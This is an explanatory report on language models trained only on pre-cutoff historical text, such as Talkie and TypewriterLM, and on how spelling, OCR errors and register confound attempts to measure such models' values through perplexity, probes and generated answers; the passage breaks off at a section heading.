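# Telling values from language form in models trained on old text

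## What are models trained on old text, and what could be mistaken for their values?

A period model is a language model trained from scratch only on text written before a stated cutoff date, such as 1913 or the end of 1930. Unlike a present-day chatbot told to play a Victorian, it has no knowledge of later events to suppress, except what it learned from misdated documents. The field is young and its terms aren't settled yet. The history newsletter resobscura, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, lists both "historical language models" and "vintage LLMs" (large language models) as names in use.

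Much of the interest in these models comes from social scientists who want to use them to learn what people of a period approved of and condemned. This is difficult because the scores from which researchers infer a model's opinions are also affected by other features of the training text. An Edwardian sermon differs from a web page in its opinions, but also in its spelling, its scanning errors and the conventions of preaching.

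### Tokens, probabilities and tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be whole words or pieces of words. A component called the tokenizer splits the text, and it uses the fewest tokens on the kind of text it was built on. The documentation of *presci-6L256d*, a small model with a cutoff of 1543, gives an extreme case. GPT-2's tokenizer, which was fitted to modern web text, uses 3.88 tokens per word on Old English and 1.37 on modernised prose.

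Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside it, so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token in turn, and researchers take logarithms to turn this product into a sum. A log-probability of zero means the model gave the text a probability of 1, and more negative values mean lower probabilities.

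Perplexity averages this over the tokens. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits. The perplexity is therefore 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

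Perplexity averages over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. Bits per byte avoids this problem. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compute it as the text's total surprise in bits divided by its length in bytes. If the three tokens above take up twelve bytes, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. If a different tokenizer cuts the same twelve bytes into six tokens and the total surprise is still six bits, perplexity drops from 4 to 2, but bits per byte stays at 0.5.

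A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it learns to answer. For period models, it is hard to find responses that no modern person or modern model wrote. Researchers can also study either kind of model with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal states to predict some property of a text, such as whether it is favorable to its subject.

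### Four period models

Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters, and its makers knew of no larger period model when they released it in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law published before 1931. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has lapsed on works up to that date. The model comes in a base version and a version tuned for conversation. It has a little knowledge from after the cutoff, including some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

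Talkie is unusually useful for comparisons because it has a modern twin, which Levine and colleagues trained with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of recent web text. The twin does better on standard tests on average, though the two perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap on knowledge tests, so about half of Talkie's apparent deficit there came from the choice of questions.

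TypewriterLM, the model of Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens dates from 1700 onwards, and 97.7 per cent of it comes from Harvard Library's digitised books. The rest includes parliamentary debates, court proceedings, scientific papers and dialogues. Most of the text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so TypewriterLM is mostly a model of nineteenth-century books, and calling it "a model from 1913" is slightly misleading. Talkie's training text also spans a long period. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, it covers the century from 1831 to 1930, probably with more from the later decades, and nothing guarantees that the model can tell those decades apart.

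Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on 80 billion tokens. daily.dev's summary of the project's page lists five cutoff years: 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1929 and 1933 models presumably share nearly all their training text, so spelling and scan quality can hardly explain a difference between them.

The Polish case is much smaller and in some ways more instructive. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and trained models of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on them. Some of the text comes from a library of transcribed literary works, which are free of scanning errors but respelled to modern rules. The rest comes from the Internet Archive and is mostly periodicals, machine-read from page images and left in the original spelling. Old spelling therefore tends to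 appear in journalism with scanning errors, while modern spelling appears in clean literary text. If the periodicals were more hostile to some group than the literary works were, a model could learn to associate that hostility with the old spelling. Kocur warns that the models reproduce period prejudice, including antisemitic statements.

### Why social scientists want them

The psychologist Michael Varnum and three co-authors propose using models trained on old text as stand-ins for research participants who are no longer alive. Their opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024), calls these simulated respondents "faux individuals". Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes their suggestions that researchers might compare how Vikings,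 ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, or explore what ancient Persians thought about gender roles.

Varnum explained the reasoning in a Scientific American interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* The dead cannot take part in experiments, so psychologists who study cultural change rely on indirect evidence such as divorce records or the vocabulary of books. Models trained on modern writing are decent substitutes for living respondents. Varnum cites an attempt to replicate 70 large survey experiments with simulated participants, in which the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from people. These models also lean towards the psychology of Western, English-speaking populations, who wrote most of their training text. He infers that a model trained on a different corpus would capture the mentality of the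 people who wrote that corpus.

Language form can distort this last inference. The result is good evidence that changing the corpus changes the answers, but weaker evidence that the answers change because attitudes did. Varnum acknowledges a different problem, that surviving texts come disproportionately from educated elites. He suggests reweighting the answers using what psychologists know about social class and checking them against other historical records. Those remedies mainly address who wrote the texts, so the effects of how the texts are written need separate treatment.

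Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, the economic historians behind Ranke-4B, also want to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs backwards in time. In *History LLMs*, they hold that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) raises the same worry about careful prompting and tuning, and extends it to style and norms as well as facts. Its objection to training on period text alone is the expense. A good part of the reason to build period models, then, is that they get the language of the period right along with its beliefs, which makes the two hard to separate.

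### What "values" means here

In this report, a model's values are its stable stances on evaluative questions. A stance is whether an answer approves, disapproves or does neither. It is stable if it stays the same when an evaluator rewords the question, reorders the options or changes the spelling. This definition does not require the model to have convictions, and it does not settle what people in 1913 thought. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models capture the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have shaped, and do not simulate past minds or populations.

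Evaluators infer a model's stance from a value measure, meaning any score that they read as evidence of that stance. Some measures use probabilities. *AI Psychometrics* gave language models standard questionnaires on personality, morals and values, took the probability each model assigned to every response option, and added these up by the questionnaires' usual scoring rules. Other measures use probes. In the most direct measure, evaluators let the model write an answer and then judge it. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) rewrote opinion-poll questions as unfinished sentences. For example, they turned a 1936 question about married women who take paid work although their husbands could support them into a sentence that Talkie had to complete with a verdict and a reason.

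The choice of measure can change the result. In *Chronologic*, period models lead when the benchmark scores the likelihood of answers, but Talkie is not particularly strong when it scores freely written ones. Public discussion rarely makes such distinctions. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report on an analysis of Talkie by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack, calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist in its headline. That may well be a fair description of what the model writes, but to establish it as a stance, one would have to show that it persists when the wording changes.

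### Three layers of surface form

Surface form is how something is written, as opposed to what it asserts or approves. The three layers that matter here are spelling, transcription errors and register. Register is the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as a sermon, a news report or a private letter, with its own vocabulary and syntax. The table shows an invented sentence in modern form and then with one layer changed at a time.

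| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Modern | It is shameful to show anger in public. |
| Old spelling | It is shamefull to shew anger in publick. |
| Damaged by optical character recognition (OCR) | lt is sharneful to sh0w an- ger in puhlic. |
| Another register (sermon) | Let no man, brethren, suffer his wrath to be seen of the multitude, for therein is his shame. |

All four versions disapprove of public anger, but a model will give them four different probabilities, and a probe or a judge that has learned to associate certain words with severity may score the sermon as the harshest. The first three versions contain the same words in the same order. The sermon is worded differently, and because it adds an audience and a command, one could dispute whether it makes quite the same statement.

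Real documents combine the layers. Kocur, drawing on a survey by Piotrowski, describes old text as having variable spelling with no standard form, plus recognition noise. How much each layer contributes depends on the language and the date. English spelling in 1913 was already close to today's, so the spelling differences in TypewriterLM's corpus come mostly from its older texts. Polish spelling was still changing after that. Rules of 1918 made *komisja* ("commission") the only standard form, where much of the earlier print had *komisya*, and another reform followed in 1936.

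### Why a raw comparison cannot identify the cause

The date of a text affects the attitudes in it, and it affects the surface form. Both then affect the score.

- date → attitudes → score
- date → surface form → score

Surface form is therefore a confound, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the same result. Suppose a period model scores 10 points lower than its modern twin on approval of women's paid work. In the simplest case, where the two influences just add up,

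$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \Delta_{\text{attitudes}} + \Delta_{\text{form}}$$

The comparison gives only the left-hand side. A gap of −10 could come entirely from a difference in values, entirely from the language of the test, or from a value difference of −15 partly hidden by a language effect of +5. A gap of zero would be just as ambiguous.

The modern twin helps by ruling out two other explanations, architecture and training computation. It cannot rule out this one, because its training text differs from Talkie's in attitudes, spelling, transcription quality, genre and subject matter. In setting out what experiments with such models require, Yakura and colleagues note that style, verbosity, capability and the tendency to refuse all vary with the cutoff, and that no available model differs in its cutoff alone. They randomly assigned 240 people to interact with Talkie or with GPT-5.5, and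 found that Talkie did more to weaken the belief that people were more moral a century ago. Random assignment let them measure the combined effect of the models' differences on participants, which was their aim. Identifying Talkie's values requires separating those differences.

Linguists don't need to separate values from form, because they study form. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026) use models each restricted to text from one of several successive periods to discover how the language changed.

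Surface form also enters at two separate places. The form of the training text determines which spellings, phrases and genres are familiar to the model, and it is fixed once training ends. The evaluator chooses the form of the test text (the question, the answer options, any passage to be scored). The score shifts with how well the two forms match. Asking both models the same modern English question holds the test text constant but not its familiarity, because the twin was trained on millions of sentences like it and the period model on few. Rewriting the question in the English of 1880 puts the twin at a disadvantage instead. Luo and colleagues encounter this problem when measuring ability, because standard benchmarks make it hard to tell weak reasoning from unfamiliarity with modern language and contexts.

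*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) provides a rare measurement of the effect of test form by itself. Liu trained a 983-million-parameter Chinese model on books selected as composed before 1840, then scored it on a chronicle compiled in the twentieth century. The cutoff applies to the wording of the training books but not to their character variants or punctuation, which come from modern editors and automatic conversion. With the chronicle as it stood, events after 1840 were 34 per cent more surprising than events up to 1820, relative to a modern reference model. After Liu converted eight variant characters and adjusted the punctuation to match the training text, the figure rose to 38 per cent. The content had not changed, so the unfamiliar conventions had been hiding part of the contrast.

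The shift is small, and it concerns knowledge of events, where nobody doubts that a real difference exists. With attitudes, we can't be sure that one does. Editing the test text can show how far a model's score depends on the form of the question. But if the Polish models have learned to link old spelling with the opinions of the periodicals, that link stays in the model whichever spelling the evaluator uses, and better editing won't remove it.

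## How much does old spelling raise perplexity, and what does the rise mean?

Spelling is the easiest part of surface form to change without changing the words, so its effect on a score is fairly easy to measure. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) includes 15 samples of English from 1500 to 1650, taken from printed books and private letters. About one in four of their words (1,941 of 7,489) needs a new spelling to match the modern standard, such as *falling* for *fallynge*.

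Respelling a text in this way, while keeping its vocabulary and word order, is called normalisation. Modernisation also replaces old words and constructions with present-day ones. Some of the best-known figures come from comparing an old text with a modernised one, so they measure much more than the effect of spelling.

### Surprise per token, per byte and in total

Perplexity comes from an average, so one can multiply it back out. If a text of $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes has a total surprise of $S$ bits, then

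$$\log_2(\text{perplexity}) = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{S}{B} = \frac{N}{B}\times\log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

Old spelling can raise $S$, the quantity of interest, but it also raises $N$. Token inflation is the percentage of extra tokens an old text needs compared with its modern equivalent. Levchenko (2026), in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, describes two causes. Some old letters, such as the Russian yat (ѣ), have no token of their own in OpenAI's tokenizer, which encodes them as raw bytes. The long s (ſ), an old form of lower-case s, has a token but is so rare in modern text that few longer tokens contain it. The tokenizer therefore breaks up words that use it.

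Manjavacas and Fonteyn warn in *Adapting vs. Pre-Training Language Models for Historical Languages* that a tokenizer fitted to present-day English may split historical words into uninformative pieces. They compared a model trained from scratch on English from 1450 to 1950 with a modern model that was trained further on the same text but kept its modern tokenizer. The model trained from scratch was better at labelling parts of speech in early modern letters, and they suspect that the other model did worse because of its tokenizer.

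The extra tokens tend to be easy to predict. *Ask a Local* (2025), a paper on detecting fabricated answers, notes that the second part of a word is easier to predict once the first part is there, so averaging favours models that cut words into more pieces. Suppose *public* is a single token with 6 bits of surprise, and *publick* is cut into three tokens with 5, 3 and 1 bits. The old spelling has 9 bits of surprise in total, 50% more than the modern one. But its average is only 3 bits per token, so perplexity falls from 64 to 8 even though the word as a whole is harder to predict.

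This happens with real models too. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, tested GPT-2, an essentially English model, on the same sentences in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. GPT-2 had its lowest perplexity in Russian, but on a separate grammar test it scored 97 per cent in English and 43 per cent in Russian, which is worse than guessing. A tokenizer trained on little Cyrillic breaks it into many small fragments, which lower the average surprise per token. GPT-2's total surprise was lowest in English, as expected.

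Bits per byte is safer, but it isn't neutral either. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, these models score lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. TypewriterLM has a vocabulary of 32,000 fitted to its own old corpus, so a gap in bits per byte between it and a modern model partly reflects their tokenizers. A lower score also doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Across 85 trained models with different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and results on four benchmarks, the strongest of which was −0.30.

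Another problem is that two texts with different spellings can differ in length in bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a long s takes two bytes and an ordinary s takes one. If both spellings had the same total surprise, the old one would have less surprise per byte.

So the total is the fairest figure for comparing two spellings of one statement. *Apples to Apples?* recommends it for any texts that mean the same thing, and found that rankings based on it stabilise at around 500 sentences. But paraphrases often differ slightly in meaning. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might be about whether anyone has a board. A normalised sentence keeps the original meaning much better than a modernised one does.

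### Levchenko's three collections

The most detailed measurements come from Levchenko, who tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small modern base model, on old sentences paired with modern versions.

Her main collection has 732 sentences from five Italian books printed between 1610 and 1689. She transcribed them from page images, had GPT-5-mini modernise them, and checked the results by hand. For contrast, she took 374 Russian sentence pairs from books of 1752 to 1801. Their spelling differs sharply from today's, but their vocabulary and syntax differ less. She also took 400 sentences from the 1840–42 edition of Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I Promessi Sposi*. The novel is a school classic with many copies online, so Qwen has very probably seen it in training. It therefore serves as a control for exposure, since a model may predict a famous old text well without being good at old language in general.

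Token inflation was 27.5 per cent for the seventeenth-century Italian on OpenAI's tokenizer, and close to zero for Manzoni. For the Russian, it was 36.3 per cent on OpenAI's tokenizer and 25.1 per cent on Qwen's. Replacing the long s with an ordinary s removed about 79 per cent of the token inflation in the seventeenth-century Italian. Other spelling habits, such as writing *u* for *v*, contributed almost nothing.

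On average, the old Italian sentences had 2.42 times the perplexity of their modern versions, the Russian ones 1.25 times and Manzoni's 1.70 times. Russian and early Italian have similar token inflation, but only the Italian is much more surprising. Levchenko infers that token inflation is mechanical and has little to do with how difficult a text is for the model. She attributes the early Italian's higher perplexity to vocabulary, syntax and register.

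### The same figures as totals

Levchenko prefers perplexity because it corrects for length. But old spelling makes a sentence longer, so dividing by length removes some of the effect under study. Her published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the totals.

| Collection | Token inflation | Mean perplexity, old and modern | Bits per token, old and modern | Perplexity ratio (Levchenko) | Total surprise, old ÷ modern (estimate) |
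|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, 1752–1801 | 25.1% | 38.2 and 36.7 | 5.26 and 5.20 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Italian, 1610–1689 | 27.5% | 115.5 and 51.8 | 6.85 and 5.69 | 2.42 | 1.53 |
| Manzoni, 1840–42 | about 0 | 41.5 and 26.6 | 5.38 and 4.73 | 1.70 | 1.14 |

For the Russian, surprise per token rises by about 1 per cent and the number of tokens by 25 per cent, so the old spelling raises the total surprise of the sentences by about 26 per cent (1.01 × 1.25 ≈ 1.26). Nearly all of that increase comes from the extra tokens, and perplexity does not reflect it because it is an average per token. The Italian increase is still larger, at about twice the Russian one, but comparing 2.42 with 1.25 would suggest a much wider gap.

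The order of the collections also changes. By perplexity ratio, Manzoni's novel is further from modern Italian than eighteenth-century Russian is from modern Russian, but by total, the Russian is further. The totals fit Levchenko's description better than her ratios do, since she calls the rise for Manzoni minimal and the rise for Russian moderate.

These estimates are approximate. They use mean perplexities, which a few very hard sentences can raise, and this probably exaggerates the Italian total in particular. The Italian and Manzoni token counts come from OpenAI's tokenizer, while the perplexities come from Qwen. If Qwen's tokenizer inflated the Italian token count by only 20 per cent, the total would be 1.44 times the modern one, and at 35 per cent it would be 1.62 times. The Russian figure has no such mismatch, but it would rise to about 1.33 if calculated from Levchenko's ratio of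 1.25 instead of the mean perplexities.

The two Russian means, 38.2 and 36.7, differ by only 4 per cent, but Levchenko's ratio of 1.25 is the average of the ratios for individual sentences, and such averages are biased upwards. For example, if one sentence has twice the perplexity of its modern version and another has half, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, although the two changes cancel out. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would avoid this.

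### When correcting the spelling seems to make things worse

GPT-5-mini may have written unusually predictable Italian, which would inflate all the Italian ratios. To check this, Levchenko took the hardest of the five books, an academic preface of 1687, and replaced only the long s, keeping the old words and syntax. Its perplexity unexpectedly rose from 174.8 to 194.0, or from 3.27 to 3.63 times that of the fully modernised version.

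She suggests that the original spelling marks the text as old, so the model assigns old words a higher probability. Without the long s, the sentence looks modern but still contains seventeenth-century vocabulary. If she is right, partial normalisation can be counterproductive, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to prepare test questions by normalising their spelling.

Token counts offer a simpler explanation. Replacing the long s rejoins broken words, and the pieces that disappear are mostly easy to predict, so the average surprise per remaining token rises. In this book the original sentences need 5,288 tokens and the modernised ones 4,125. If the replacement removes 79 per cent of that difference, as it does on average, about 4,370 tokens remain. The total surprise then falls from roughly 39,400 bits to 33,200, compared with 23,700 for the modernised version.

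Normalising the long s very probably made the text easier to predict overall, though the mismatch between tokenizers makes the exact numbers uncertain. Surprise per token rose by only 2 per cent, from 7.45 to 7.60 bits, so total surprise falls if the replacement removes more than 2 per cent of the tokens. On OpenAI's tokenizer, it removes about 17 per cent. Levchenko's explanation may still account for part of the rise per token.

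On this estimate, the long s accounts for about two-fifths of the preface's excess over modern Italian, a larger share than the perplexities suggest. Most of the excess still comes from vocabulary and syntax, as she argues, along with whatever GPT-5-mini's smooth prose contributes.

The same mechanism may also explain another of her results. Within individual books, sentences with more token inflation tended to have slightly lower perplexity ratios (correlations between −0.13 and −0.43). Levchenko takes this as more evidence that token inflation and perplexity are separate. But averaging would also produce a negative correlation if long-s words added easily predicted tokens to the sentences that contain many of them.

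### Genre and sentence length

Token inflation was nearly the same in all five Italian books, between 26 and 30 per cent, but the perplexity ratios varied widely. The academic preface of 1687 had the highest ratio, 3.22, and a book of descriptive portraits printed two years later had the lowest, 1.81. The oldest book, a religious treatise of 1610, had a ratio of 2.44. The books with the highest and lowest ratios are almost contemporary, so their dates can't explain the gap, which Levchenko attributes to genre.

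That is plausible, but the portraits supply just 36 sentences, and each genre has only one book, so the effect of genre can't be separated here from the effects of author, subject and sentence length. Length clearly matters. A devotional sentence of 239 characters has one of the lowest perplexities, 17, while a 31-character fragment containing an abbreviated title has the highest, nearly 2,700. In a short fragment, the first few tokens, for which the model has no context, make up most of the average. A model trained on old sermons and one trained on old minutes could score differently for these reasons alone, without any difference in the opinions they express.

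### The effect of telling the model the date

Levchenko also put a short line stating the language and century before each historical sentence. Perplexity on the Italian books fell by 58 per cent on average. It fell by about 65 per cent on the four other books and by 43 per cent on the academic preface. For Russian it fell by 17 per cent, which brought perplexity on the old sentences below that on the modern ones. She concludes that much of the difficulty is a mismatch of expectations that a label can correct.

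Her description of the test mentions prompting only the historical sentences, and she compares the prompted Russian with modern sentences that had no prompt, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the date. Any opening line in Italian gives the model some context for the first words, which are the hardest to predict. The Italian figures suggest that this context explains part of the drop. A 58 per cent drop from 115.5 leaves a perplexity of about 49, slightly below the 51.8 of the unprompted modern sentences, and it would be strange if one line made seventeenth-century Italian easier to predict than modern Italian.

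Two further runs would settle whether Levchenko's reading is right. One would put a corresponding line before the modern sentences, and the other would give the old sentences a wrong date or an irrelevant remark of the same length. If the correct date helped much more than the wrong one, the reading would be right. Without those runs, the 58 per cent is an upper estimate of what the date contributes.

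### Surprising but still similar in meaning

A model can represent what a sentence is about even when it predicts the sentence poorly. Levchenko tested this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1. The similarity between the old Italian sentences and their modern versions was 0.88 with OpenAI's embedding model, 0.85 with Google's LaBSE and 0.94 in the internal states of Qwen, the model that had given the old text high perplexity. Random baselines were between 0.22 and 0.35. Similarity was slightly lower for sentences with a high perplexity ratio (a correlation of −0.29) and was almost unrelated to token inflation.

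This result is encouraging for libraries, which mainly want to find documents about a topic. It is less reassuring for the study of attitudes, because embedding similarity mostly reflects subject. "It is shameful to show anger" would probably also score high against "it is not shameful to show anger". The internal states of models like Qwen can also give high similarities to unrelated sentences, so the 0.94 needs to be compared with a baseline from Qwen itself. Still, the result shows that high perplexity on an old text is poor evidence that a model has missed its content.

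### Portuguese in two spellings

Counting characters instead of tokens avoids most of these problems, and a group working on Iberian languages had done so some years earlier. Pichel, Gamallo and Alegria (2018), in *Measuring language distance among historical varieties using perplexity*, divided Portuguese from the twelfth to the twentieth century into six periods, with between 1.3 and 1.7 million words of training text for each. For each period they built a simple statistical model that predicts the next character from the preceding six. The distance between two periods is the average perplexity when each period's model predicts the other's text:

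$$\text{distance}(A,B)=\frac{PP(\text{text}_B,\ \text{model}_A)+PP(\text{text}_A,\ \text{model}_B)}{2}$$

They then converted the whole corpus to one common spelling of 34 symbols, roughly based on pronunciation, and measured everything again.

| Periods compared | Original spelling | Common spelling |
|---|---|---|
| 16th–18th century and late 20th | 7.13 | 4.70 |
| Medieval and late 20th century | 7.41 | 5.93 |
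| 16th–18th century and medieval | 5.41 | 4.44 |
| 16th–18th century and early 19th | 6.37 | 4.35 |
| Late 20th century and itself | 3.01 | 3.12 |

The last row is a floor, because a model has some perplexity even on new text from its own period. With that floor subtracted, the common spelling removes about three-fifths of the distance between the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries and the late twentieth. For medieval Portuguese it removes just over a third, presumably because more of the words and grammar had changed. The common spelling hardly changes the floor, so it has not simply made all text easier to predict. The group's earlier work put the distance between Spanish and Portuguese at 7.74, so in original spelling, Portuguese of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries looks almost as far from today's Portuguese as Spanish does.

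Pichel and colleagues conclude that the common spelling compresses the distances between periods without altering the relations between them, but their tables contain an exception. In the original spelling, the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries are closer to the Middle Ages than to the early nineteenth century, while in the common spelling they are slightly closer to the nineteenth. The choice of spelling therefore changes when the language appears to have broken with its medieval past.

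The same group then applied the measure to English and Spanish as well, in *Measuring diachronic language distance using perplexity* (Pichel Campos, Gamallo Otero and Alegria Loinaz, 2019). The measure picked up the changes that historians of those languages had already described. *A Methodology to Measure the Diachronic Language Distance between Three Languages* compares Galician with Portuguese and Spanish from the Middle Ages onwards, again in both original and transcribed spelling. Evaluators of period models could also run every comparison in both spellings, which takes little extra work.

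Averaging the two directions loses some information. *Vulgaris* (2020) uses the measure on about four centuries of early Italian and also looks at the ratio between the directions, because a later model may predict earlier text better or worse than an earlier model predicts later text. The direction is essential for period models. Qwen is a modern model, so Levchenko's figures describe how old spelling affects a modern twin, and much of that spelling would be ordinary for a period model.

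### Events described in one style

When language form can't be removed from a comparison, it can be held constant. Researchers have tested both of the larger English period models this way. To see how well Talkie predicts the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured the model's surprisal on them in bits per byte. Surprisal rises after the 1930 cutoff, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

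Luo and colleagues checked TypewriterLM's cutoff with the same method, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 that they collected from Wikipedia timelines. They put each event's description into a fixed template that asks what the model thinks of the event and gives its year. They scored only the description and the sentence with the year, so the rest of the template provided context without adding to the score. The same precaution would suit Levchenko's dating prompt.

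Modern editors wrote every description, whether the event took place in 1820 or 1950. The unfamiliar style therefore raises a period model's surprisal for events on both sides of its cutoff, so the relevant measure is the change between them. For TypewriterLM, the average rises from 1.24 bits per byte before 1913 to 1.60 after. For Talkie, on the same events but with its own cutoff, it rises from 1.14 to 1.61. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, surprisal stays roughly level from decade to decade and falls slightly for recent ones, so the later events aren't harder to predict in general.

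The change in surprise across the cutoff matters more than its level, as a conversational version of TypewriterLM shows. Luo and colleagues made this version by training the model further on about a thousand examples. On the same events, its surprise was 1.96 bits per byte before the cutoff and 2.54 after. This small amount of tuning raised surprise by more than crossing the cutoff did, although it taught the model next to nothing about history. The ratio of after to before was 1.30 in both versions.

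The design holds style constant but not vocabulary. Descriptions of later events contain names and inventions that rarely or never appear in the training text of a model from 1913. The year is also part of the scored text, so "1964" adds some surprisal whatever the event. Scoring the descriptions without their years would remove that effect. These differences are not a serious problem for a test of cutoffs, since new words are also a sign of new times, but they would be for a test of attitudes, because a modern view often comes with modern terms for it.

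### What a surprise score can say about values

The size of the spelling effect is the first obstacle to reading values from perplexity. On the rough figures above, old spelling adds about 23 bits to an average Russian sentence, making it about eight million times less probable under the model. The word that states the verdict, such as *right* or *wrong*, is often a single token, and changing it may shift the total by only a few bits. If an evaluator compares an old-spelling statement of one opinion with a modern-spelling statement of another, the spelling will probably determine which one the model gives the higher probability.

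When spelling and wording are identical, the comparison becomes meaningful, but it still measures how expected a statement is, which is different from approval. Temperance sermons condemn drunkenness, yet a model trained on them would predict descriptions of it very well. Likewise, a defence of slavery might have low perplexity because the model was trained on the writing of planters, or because it was trained on the writing of abolitionists who quoted planters to refute them.

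If a period model has higher perplexity on a modern text about women's rights than on an old text against them, that is no evidence that the model opposes those rights. It is more informative to compare two statements that differ only in their verdict, and to measure the difference in total surprise in both the period model and its twin. Even then, the result only shows which verdict the training text made more likely in that context, and scoring answers by probability has its own complications.

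Perplexity is more directly useful for checking the test. An evaluator can measure a period model's perplexity on the wording of a questionnaire and compare it with the model's perplexity on ordinary prose of its period. If the questionnaire scores far higher, its wording is largely unfamiliar to the model, and a weak or erratic answer may be a response to the phrasing.

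## How do scanning errors affect what a model learns and how it scores?

Old spellings came from the printers, while scanning errors came much later, when libraries photographed the pages and ran optical character recognition (OCR) software on the images. The number of errors depends on the paper, the typeface, the layout and the software, so it can differ widely between two books from the same year.

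Like old spelling, scanning errors can affect a score through the training text or the test text. A typed questionnaire contains no scanning errors, but an evaluator who measures perplexity on scanned sermons or runs a probe on scanned editorials has to deal with errors in the test text too.

### Training on damaged text

Levine and colleagues, who made Talkie, measured how scanning errors affect learning by training models on three versions of the same pre-1931 texts: conventional OCR, the same OCR cleaned with regular expressions (search patterns that catch typical garbage), and human transcription. In their sample of messy text, a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" has become "e^merald ^reen". Averaged over 63 tests, learning efficiency with conventional OCR was 30 per cent of that with human transcription, and cleaning the OCR raised it to 68 per cent.

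They describe these percentages both as learning efficiency and as performance for a given amount of computation, which are different measures. The loss is large in either case, but if efficiency has its usual meaning, a model trained on raw OCR needs about 3.3 times as much computation to reach the same results (1/0.30), and one trained on cleaned OCR needs about 1.5 times as much.

Scanning errors also complicate comparisons with the modern twin, which was trained on web text that was never scanned. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR, along with differences in subject matter, explains why Talkie does worse on some benchmarks. Attitude questions also require reading comprehension, because a model that often misses a "not" or an "unless" will give erratic answers regardless of the values expressed in its training text.

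The experiment seems to have measured only ability. Giving the same three models a questionnaire on attitudes would take little work and be very informative, because the models differ only in how their training text was transcribed.

An older experiment comes closer to attitudes. Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, trained pairs of identically configured models from scratch, one on OCR text and the other on a corrected version of the same documents. They did this in Dutch, English, French and German. For each word they listed the $k$ words that each model placed closest to it, and measured how far the two lists agreed:

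$$\text{overlap@}k=\frac{|\text{neighbours}_{\text{OCR}}\cap\text{neighbours}_{\text{clean}}|}{k}$$

If five of a word's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.5. These neighbourhoods matter for studying values because researchers have long used them to infer attitudes from old text, for example by checking whether the word for an occupation is closer to words for men or for women.

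Todorov and Colavizza found that in French, where OCR got 6 per cent of characters wrong, the best models agreed on more than 80 per cent of neighbours when comparing the nearest 5 per cent of the vocabulary. In German, where OCR got 24 per cent of characters wrong, agreement reached 80 per cent only when comparing the nearest 55 per cent. That agreement is weak, because two random lists of that size would share 55 per cent of their words on average.

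Some disagreement would occur even without scanning errors, because two models trained on the same clean text from different random starting points also differ. Measuring that difference would show how much of the gap is due to OCR. The corpora were also small. The largest, in German, had 16 million characters, and Talkie's corpus is tens of thousands of times larger. More text may well help a model average out the errors. BERT and ALBERT, which are transformers like today's language models, generally coped worse than simpler methods on the three smaller corpora but did best on the German one, even though its OCR was poor. Todorov and Colavizza consider corpus size a possible explanation and call for more experiments.

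### Analysing damaged text

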